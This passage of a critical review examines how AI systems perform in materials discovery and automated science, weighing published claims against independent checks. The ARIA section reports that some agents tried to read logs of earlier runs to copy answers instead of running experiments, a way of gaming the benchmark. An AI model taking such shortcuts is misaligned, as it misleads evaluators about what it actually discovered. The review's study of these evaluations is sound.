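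The 2.2 million crystals were below the hull of previously known compounds, but many competed with one another, as A₃B and A₂B do in the example. Once GNoME's crystals were also counted as competitors, 381,000 remained on the hull. Other groups had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that some of the predictions are right. That count doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

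Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known type of structure. That objection seems mild, since a new compound with a familiar structure can still be useful. Their more serious objection is that many entries ignore disorder by putting nearly identical elements, such as terbium and samarium, on separate sites, when the two would almost certainly mix in a real sample.

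Some entries also have no plausible use. Cheetham and Seshadri counted about 41,700 entries, or 11% of the roughly 385,000, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the methods were promising, provided that people who know crystals and synthesis were more involved.

### The A-Lab and its X-ray data

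In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) tested whether the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, could make predicted compounds without human help. The targets were on the hull or less than 10 meV above it. Software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target, another program used the results to propose a different recipe.

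The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Even at that speed, trying to make all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals would take about 300 years.

The dispute is about the X-ray step. X-rays scatter from the layers of atoms in a powder and produce a pattern of peaks that depends on the spacing of the atoms and which elements they are. In a Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit doesn't prove that the model is right, because the pattern of an ordered crystal may differ from that of a disordered one only by a few weak extra peaks. When the elements have similar numbers of electrons, these peaks can be too faint to see. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculate that for iron and cobalt, the extra peaks would reach at most 0.04% of the height of the strongest peak.

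In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted ordered crystals. In other cases, a known compound or a mixture of known compounds explained the diffraction pattern better. They argue that anyone claiming a new material has to test whether known materials could explain the data, not just whether the new one fits.

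The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in 2026 with *Author Correction*, which reports that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the work. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so the count is now 36 of 57. They also wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". That is a generous reading of the original summary, which said the A-Lab had "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

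The two sides still count successes differently, because the A-Lab team includes partly disordered versions of a target. By that definition, the robots made most of their targets, which is a real achievement in automation. But Leeman and colleagues were right to dispute the widely noticed claim that the A-Lab had found dozens of materials unknown to science.

Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target. Of the 17 targets it never made, 11 involved reactions that were too slow at the temperatures and heating times it used, and people made two of them by regrinding the powder and heating it further. A few others probably failed because DFT had wrongly predicted that they were stable, in which case no recipe would have worked.

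### A compound made to order

Other researchers had to search GNoME's crystals for useful ones, whereas Microsoft's MatterGen can generate crystals with a chosen property. Like an image generator, it starts with noise, here a random arrangement of atoms, and refines it step by step into a crystal. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it further on crystals with known properties so that users could request a particular value.

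For the laboratory test, the researchers requested four values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists being squeezed. MatterGen generated 8,192 candidates for each value, or 32,768 in all. Automatic filters cut these to 75, experts picked four, and the laboratory managed to make one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The requested value for this compound was 200 gigapascals (GPa), and density functional theory (DFT) predicted 222 GPa for the ordered crystal. The sample was disordered, and its four measurements averaged 158 GPa; the highest was 169 GPa.

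Zeni and colleagues say the result is within 20% of the target. The highest measurement is about 16% below the target, but the average is 21% below. They prefer the highest because gaps in the pressed powder probably made it seem softer than the solid material. This is reasonable, though picking the highest of four measurements also makes the prediction look more accurate.

The measurement was indirect as well. The team pressed a tiny tip into the sample to find its Young's modulus, E, which describes resistance to stretching, and converted it with

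bulk modulus = E ÷ [3 × (1 − 2ν)].

Poisson's ratio, ν, describes how much a material narrows when stretched. The team used a calculated value of 0.30. If the true value were 0.27, the average would fall from 158 GPa to about 137 GPa, and at 0.33 it would rise to about 186 GPa.

It's also doubtful that the compound was new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that it belongs to a family of tantalum–chromium oxides known since 1971. A close relative, with equal amounts of the two metals, was in the dataset that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty, and several ordered versions of it were in the training data. The compound MatterGen generated was meant to have twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray data and got a ratio of 57 to 43, closer to the equal amounts in the known compound. The original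 fit had set the atoms' vibration to zero, which is physically impossible. Juelsholt acknowledges that the new ratio may also be off because he didn't know the details of the instrument.

The known compound also has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than any value measured for MatterGen's sample. So MatterGen turned a request into a compound that somebody could make, but didn't improve on what chemists already had.

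### How often the predictions work

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida ran a stricter test in 2026. They tried to make 34 compounds that at least one of three databases listed as stable or nearly so, melting the ingredients for each together with an electric arc. Only eight formed an ordered crystal at the intended composition, and two of those had a different structure from the predicted one. Three of the eight, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, had never been reported before. Among the failures, ten formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal and eleven separated into other compounds.

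The failures were fairly predictable. Eleven of the 34 compounds met three criteria: they were below the hull in one database, had less than a 20% predicted chance of disorder, and had a structure that was stable against small vibrations in simulation. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this rule in the same 34 results, so it needs testing on new compounds. But it takes almost no effort to apply, and even a less accurate rule would save a lot of laboratory time.

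An earlier study that Di Gianluca and colleagues cite did much better, with 15 of 16 predicted compounds forming as expected. Its targets came from one well-understood chemical family, and those that formed most cleanly were at least 130 meV below the hull. Another group got none of its 15 to form. The odds that a compound listed as stable in the database will form can therefore vary widely with the chemistry and the margin below the hull.

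### What newer laboratories have published

The A-Lab has since worked on the recipes themselves. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes using its robots to study how pairs of powders react when heated. This work addresses the step where most of the lab's attempts failed. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that scarce data and complicated synthesis limit AI in this field unless people combine it with chemical knowledge.

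Others are working on identification. *Dara* (2025) presents software that considers several explanations of an X-ray pattern, as Leeman and colleagues wanted. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends checking ambiguous samples with a second kind of measurement.

Some autonomous laboratories optimise a known type of material instead of looking for new crystals. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes one such lab, PoLARIS, which searches for better light-emitting particles. The article is a news repost, so it is a weak source. The particles could be useful, but they aren't an energy technology.

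Companies have announced much larger plans. Periodic Labs, co-founded by Cubuk, launched in 2025 with $300 million to build autonomous laboratories, and Google DeepMind said it would open one in Britain in 2026. Money and robots should allow more experiments, but they aren't evidence that the experiments will find better materials.

### From a sample to a device

A compound can be new, stable and easy to make and still be useless in a battery. Many researchers want to replace the flammable liquid electrolyte in lithium-ion batteries with a solid that lithium ions can move through. GNoME's catalogue contains 528 promising lithium conductors. An AI agent described in *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (2026) proposed two more, LiErCl₄ and LiErBr₄, with predicted conductivities of 63.4 and 4.5 millisiemens per centimetre. Typical liquid electrolytes reach about 10 at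 room temperature.

The higher figure would be exceptional, but such predictions are very sensitive to small errors. An ion has to cross energy barriers to move through the solid, and the simulation puts the barrier in LiErCl₄ at 0.14 electronvolts. If the barrier were actually 0.19 and nothing else changed, the conductivity at room temperature would be about a seventh as high, or roughly 9. High conductivity also isn't enough, according to *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), because the solid's mechanical behaviour and its contact with the electrodes matter too. A material that conducts well may still crack or react with the lithium it touches.

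Projects that put their samples into devices from the start have done better. In 2024 a German-led team reported a search for molecules that carry charge out of a perovskite solar cell, a newer type of cell that can be made from solution. The researchers made about 100 molecules, tested them in otherwise identical cells, trained a model on the measured efficiencies and used it to choose about 50 more. The best cell reached an efficiency of 26.2%, or 25.9% when independently certified.

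In 2025 MIT researchers reported similar work on fuel-cell catalysts with a robotic system called CRESt. Over three months it explored more than 900 combinations of elements and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, and the team then used it in a working fuel cell.

| Project | Candidates | Made | Tested in a device |
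|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | Over 1 billion, cut to 381,000 | 736, by other groups | None reported |
| A-Lab | 57 | 36, plus 4 unclear | None reported |
| MatterGen | 32,768, cut to 75, then 4 | 1 | None reported |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8, of which 3 new | None reported |
| Solar-cell molecules | About 1 million | About 150 | About 150, in solar cells |
| CRESt | Over 900 | Over 900 | Best catalyst, in a fuel cell |

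The solar-cell and catalyst teams could measure something close to what they wanted, efficiency or current, much as AlphaEvolve can time a program on the chip where it will run. They didn't need to prove that a crystal was new, and they could accept a disordered mixture if it worked. But their searches were slower because each data point required a physical sample, whereas GNoME could screen a billion candidates only because it didn't have to make any of them.

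Neither result shows that the device will last. A solar panel has to survive decades of heat and moisture, and a battery thousands of charges, so testing durability can take far longer than the search for the material. Reactor alloys take even longer to test because they also need years of irradiation.

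## Systems that carry out whole research projects

The A-Lab's robots could mix powders and choose new recipes, but people decided which compounds to make and what counted as success. Automated research systems take over more of that work. They link several stages of research, from proposing a hypothesis to writing up the result, and use language models for the stages that require judgement.

### The common design

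Most of these systems follow similar steps. A person supplies a topic or a goal. A language model proposes ideas, searches the literature to discard any already published, and plans an experiment. If the experiment is a computer program, an agent writes and runs it. Otherwise, people or robots carry it out in a laboratory. An agent then analyses the data, which may lead to another round. Some systems finish by writing a paper for a second model to review.

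Parts of this automation are fairly old. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) describes the laboratory robots Adam and Eve, which by 2008 were testing substances on yeast cells, evaluating the results and choosing what to try next. Language models have since greatly widened the range of possible questions.

Scoring is also less reliable for whole research projects. AlphaEvolve can time a program, and Lean can check a proof, but no exact test shows whether a hypothesis is interesting or a conclusion follows from the data. Systems that carry out whole projects therefore often use one language model to judge the work of another. Mistakes also add up from stage to stage. If a system gets each of six stages right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 53% of its projects will be free of mistakes.

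### Papers written by The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist needs no laboratory because it studies only machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns a broad theme into a finished paper, which usually takes from several hours to a little over 15. The team came from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities.

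The system organizes its experiments as a tree. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and graphs. An agent writes the code and runs it for up to an hour, and a model that can read images checks the graphs. If the code crashes or a graph makes no sense, the system marks the node as faulty. It then extends several nodes at once, sometimes repairing a faulty one and otherwise improving the most promising of those that worked.

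The tree grows in four stages. The system gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which matter. Each stage starts from the best node of the previous one. In one run, the system studied whether slowing part of a model's learning would stop the model from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a handwritten digit by its colour. In later nodes, the system fixed a crash, added photographs of faces and birds, and balanced the colours so that every group contained some examples.

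An "Automated Reviewer" reads the finished paper, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen in training, and compared its decisions with a conference's real ones. Its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on papers that deserved acceptance and on papers that didn't.

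The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers had equal scores but tended to make opposite kinds of error. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of those it should have accepted. For the human reviewers, these rates were 17% and 52%. If a system wrote 100 papers and ten were good, the Automated Reviewer would accept about eight of the good ones and 47 of the bad ones at these rates, while the human reviewers would accept about five good ones and 15 bad ones. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different conference. But a lenient reviewer would let through many bad papers from a system that can write as many as someone will pay for.

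Lu and colleagues also found that papers improved with newer models and more computing power. That seems likely, but the evidence comes from the same lenient reviewer.

The team ran a better test with human reviewers. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored below the threshold.

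The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which was the workshop's subject. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

The system chose its own ideas within the workshop's theme and ran all the experiments, and nobody edited the text. But the researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking that the code did what the paper claimed. They point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost, but someone would still have had to find them. The one-in-three success rate applies to papers that experts had already selected, and the rate for everything the system wrote was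 probably lower.

Language models have also improved a great deal since the workshop, so newer ones would probably write code that crashes less often and cite sources more accurately. Sakana AI lists weak ideas and a lack of rigour among the system's other faults, and those may be harder to fix.

### Co-Scientist and the literature

Google's Co-Scientist stops earlier, after producing a ranked list of hypotheses for people to test. Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* describes how one agent reviews proposed ideas and another pits them against each other in an "idea tournament". Other agents combine and refine the winners, and a supervisor program divides up the work.

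The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two ideas have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

An idea rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 about 64% of the time. If it loses, its rating falls by more than it would have risen after a win. The judge is a language model, so a high rating means that an idea does well in arguments before that model. The developers found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct on a set of hard science questions. This is encouraging, but those questions had known answers, and the pattern may not hold for new hypotheses that haven't been tested.

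*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, presented the system in Nature in May 2026. One of its laboratory tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs for the disease, and expert oncologists chose which to test. In the 2025 preprint, three of the five drugs tested reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish, but many substances do that without helping patients. One of the three, binimetinib, wasn't a new idea, since doctors had already tried it in a small leukaemia trial published in 2019.

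In a second test, Stanford researchers used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against scarring of the liver. Google Cloud said in its slides that Co-Scientist identified three new targets and that experiments "validated these hypotheses". But the researchers reported that drugs aimed at two of the three targets reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already known to act against scarring.

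The best-known test is the hardest to interpret. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces travel inside a virus's shell, but a virus can usually infect only a few species. The team had found that the shells pick up tails from several kinds of virus, which lets the DNA enter many species. Before publishing this, the team asked Co-Scientist how the DNA spreads, and after two days it ranked the same explanation first.

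The answer was unpublished, so Co-Scientist couldn't have copied it from a journal. But the team's 2023 paper had already shown that the shells take tails from viruses, so the remaining step was fairly small. Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had been published separately and the system had put them together. Doing that quickly is useful because nobody can read everything, and researchers miss connections between papers. The result is weaker evidence that the system could propose something the literature doesn't already suggest. Penadés also chose a question that he knew had an answer.

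### Robin, Kosmos and the interpretation of data

Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. Its paper appeared in Nature alongside Co-Scientist's. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of Robin's three agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and the third, Finch, interprets laboratory data. The paper's summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), calls the approach "semi-autonomous".

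The team chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, as the disease to study. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina takes in the debris that light-sensitive cells shed. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer take in more. People treated cells with the suggested drugs and measured how much labelled material each cell had taken in, using flow cytometry, which passes cells through a laser one at a time. Finch analysed the measurements, and Robin proposed the next drugs.

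According to FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, the most promising was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. The 2025 preprint reports that it raised the cells' uptake to about 7.5 times that of untreated cells. Robin also proposed a test of which genes had become more active. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* reports that the test pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, and that Robin later identified a second promising compound, KL001. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, adds that the team repeated some of the work in cells taken directly from human donors.

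A 7.5-fold increase is large, but it was measured in cells in a dish and doesn't show that swallowing more debris would slow the loss of sight. Ripasudil would also have to reach the back of the eye in a sufficient dose, whereas glaucoma drops act at the front. Its existing use makes a trial easier to start, but the trial would be slow because the disease progresses over years. Robin found a reasonable candidate for further testing, though many drugs at this stage later fail.

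Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released a successor called Kosmos in November 2025. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of analysis code and produces a report with a source for each statement. It does not run laboratory experiments.

Its developers asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports:

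| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82% |
| Interpretation combining several findings | 11 of 19 | 58% |

Readers would most want to rely on the interpretations, but only about 58% of them were right. With a sample of just 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. If the errors were independent, a finding that depended on one statement of each type would be entirely right about 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). Kosmos may still save its users a lot of work, since they can follow the sources and discard what is wrong. But that checking requires experts, and more of them as Kosmos writes more reports.

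### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave only high-level direction.

Claude was asked to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and about 950 agents worked on the task for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein.

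Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the family ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long. When one of the viruses infects a *Staphylococcus* bacterium, the cell makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in separate pieces. The team suggests that these pieces may direct the enzyme, much as RNA directs CRISPR. But nobody has shown what the system does or that it can edit a gene. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" but told the UN Security Council that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

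Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same genetic system, which it calls "jumbotrons". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, says the group had worked on it for four years and had shared its research with Claude. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar proteins. He had discussed unpublished work with Claude, which also had access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions.

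Mestre wrote that he "cannot demonstrate" that his work was used, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He considers it possible that the model trained on his material, but more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' transcripts, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. It also acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the repeats beside it.

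Anthropic's strongest evidence is its record of the session, in which an agent examines the raw DNA and remarks on the repeats. Yoon and colleagues also traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which makes it believable that Claude recognised the pattern from the sequence. But a session record can't show what a model learned in training, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The accusation of leaked work therefore remains unproven, and either side would find it difficult to settle publicly.

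Mestre's other explanation is easier to assess, and he has a good point. People chose the enzyme family and did all the laboratory work, and Mestre says experts had prepared the dataset in advance. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists or experts in the field, and that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of a CRISPR pioneer. Still, the agents did considerably more than follow a fixed analysis. They did a large and tedious search, made the shortlist and spotted the anomaly.

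The dispute was still unresolved in November, when Anthropic published a second result and Mestre complained again. The new result concerned vaults, which are hollow protein shells of unknown function. Animal cells contain thousands of them. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found possible vault proteins in 29 large groups of bacteria and in some viruses. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports that Mestre had been writing a program, also with Claude's help, to model how such proteins assemble. He found the coincidence suspicious, and Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analysis.

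The vault project is more informative about success rates. Claude helped choose 44 genes, which the researchers put into bacteria. Fifteen yielded protein they could purify, and seven of those (16% of the 44) formed vault-like particles. Anthropic says Claude helped cut the purification from three days to 90 minutes, but also that some of its ideas led to useless experiments. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026).

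### A model in charge of a robotic laboratory

People handled the cells in all of these biology projects. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed the tests and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. The goal was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a test tube using machinery extracted from cells. The mixture has many ingredients, and small changes in their proportions affect its price and how much protein it makes.

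GPT-5 proposed mixtures, software checked that the robots could prepare them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best one lowered ingredient costs from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, about 40% below the best earlier published result, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

The saving is useful and was measured in a laboratory. People set the goal, maintained the machines and supplied the reagents. The saving applies to one protein, chosen partly because it glows, which makes it easy to measure, and other proteins might need a different recipe. The comparison with earlier work also doesn't separate GPT-5's contribution from the robots'. A conventional search program given 36,000 attempts might have done nearly as well, just as random search with a sensible hint matched the language model that arranged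 fuel rods.

The task suited a robot unusually well because a robot can prepare hundreds of small reactions on one plate and read their glow within hours, whereas a sample of reactor steel may need years of irradiation. Most laboratory work is also more varied than this task. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that biology needs robots able to do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct, and that such robots aren't close.

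### Confirmation by other groups

Outside groups have confirmed little of this so far. Sakana AI has released The AI Scientist's code, so anyone can run the system, but nobody appears to have independently reproduced the findings of the paper that passed review. Nobody appears to have reproduced Robin's results with ripasudil or Co-Scientist's with leukaemia drugs either. Collaborators at Stanford and Imperial did the liver and virus experiments, which is better than a company testing its own system but isn't replication. Another laboratory should be able to test the new protein mixture easily, but none appears to have published a result.

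The dispute gives the enzyme system more outside support than most. If Mestre's group found the same genes and repeats over four years of its own work, the pattern is almost certainly real, whoever deserves the credit. Amodei also said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. Similarly, Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas told Science that earlier studies had pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and their viruses, and that the advance was showing that the particles form.

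## How automated research fares when others check it

The developers of automated research systems usually decide which results the public sees, and peer review does little to correct for this because its decisions are partly random. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten such papers has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to disclose the rejections.

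A system may also have seen the answer in its training data or inferred it from the question. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes models that got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays, probably because they could infer the answers from the wording.

Language models that review papers can be too generous, as the reviewer built for The AI Scientist was. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a reviewing model and three people judge five papers by their automated research system. The model, which some of the same researchers had built, accepted three of the five. The people's scores averaged 5.00 out of 10, where 5 means "borderline reject" and 6 "borderline accept", and no paper averaged as high as 6. Their overall average was still close to the 5.08 for papers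 submitted to the conference whose rules they followed.

### Questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that avoids most of these problems. They took questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so no model could have read the answers. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented graphics chips. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

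One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that people control separately by changing the weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without being given the right answers, when a model for tables of data has become less accurate.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day (included in the six days) and asked for clearer writing. The agents did better than expected, since nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

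The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personality paper, the agent had picked the five main traits by hand, for no clear reason. It measured them mostly by counting words typical of each trait, after training the model on text full of such words, so the test was partly circular. In a fair comparison, its method was no better than an existing one.

In the alarm paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent recommended a simpler alarm instead, which Nguyen thought was largely other people's work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but 0.60 on real data.

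Judging by the logs, the agents seem to have given up on ideas too early. The one studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A reviewing model rejected every draft, often for reasons the human reviewers later gave, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. When the team tried the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and also contributed nothing new.

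Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so the test doesn't show that people would have done better in that time. But the faults are specific and serious, and both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. The result seems to be good evidence that these agents were much better at running experiments than at choosing them.

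### Repeating published experiments

Replicating a published result is easier to score than original research because a judge can compare the attempt with the original. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 well-known papers into 310 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has one hour on a seventh of a data-centre chip to reproduce that figure. Many of the original experiments were far too big to run within these limits, so the agent often has to devise a smaller one that tests the same claim.

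The team, from the company Inherent, trained a model, Faraday, on 242 of the tasks, all from machine learning. They set aside the other 68, from papers that apply AI to science, for testing. Faraday has 27 billion weights and directs a much larger model, GPT-5.5, which writes code for it.

GPT-5.5 also judged the attempts, using criteria that Claude Opus 4.7 had written for the task. It had ten minutes to inspect each attempt, along with the code and the original figure. It gave scores from 0 to 1 for how well the figure matched, whether the results supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested that claim, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent had been honest. The overall score was the average of the five.

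Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. It beat both on 60% of the 68 test tasks, where its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Some of the differences would matter to a scientist. For a figure from the GNoME paper on predicted crystals, Faraday repeated each training run five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5, in its best attempt, ran each one once.

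These scores depend on how accurate the judge is, and Faraday had been trained to score well with that same judge. When human experts ranked some of the same attempts, their agreement with the judge was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This means the experts and the judge put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two human experts agreed with each other on about 65%. Falck and colleagues had picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. People preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had already given Faraday a large lead in all 41. As the team acknowledges, this doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

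The agents may also have benefited from remembering the papers, which were already public. Every agent did worse on newer papers, and the team suspects this is partly because the models' training data contain less about them.

### The laws of an invented world

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, tested AI agents in made-up worlds so that they could not answer from memory. ARIA staff programmed five small worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. An agent could use three to six simulated instruments and had up to 24 hours to work out the rules.

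In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the cause-and-effect world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three rules. If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules.

That is fairly impressive, and it counts against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. But the scoring was generous. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world, and Rowstron and Chadha (2026) explain in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* that wrong rules did not lower the score. An agent that found three rules and invented two false ones would score the same as one that found three and invented none. In real research, someone would have to take time to disprove the false ones.

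In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. ARIA doesn't consider this irrational, because old logs are useful evidence. But a copied answer doesn't show that an agent can discover anything, and it doesn't independently confirm the earlier answer. Someone who looked only at the final answers could have mistaken copying for discovery. To prevent copying, ARIA sealed off each run from the others.

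### What a success cost

The DeepScientist paper is especially useful because it reports the system's failures, which few developers publish. Weng and colleagues gave the system three problems in computer science: working out which agent in a team caused a task to fail, making language models run faster, and detecting text written by AI. For each problem, it started from the best published method and looked for a better one. A language model scored every idea, and the system tested only the most promising ones.

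| Stage | Number | Share of all ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas generated | About 5,000 | 100% |
| Ideas tested | About 1,100 | 22% |
| Improvements found | 21 | 0.4% |

About 1.9% of the tests therefore succeeded (21 ÷ 1,100). The whole project cost about $100,000, so each success cost

$100,000 ÷ 21 ≈ $4,800.

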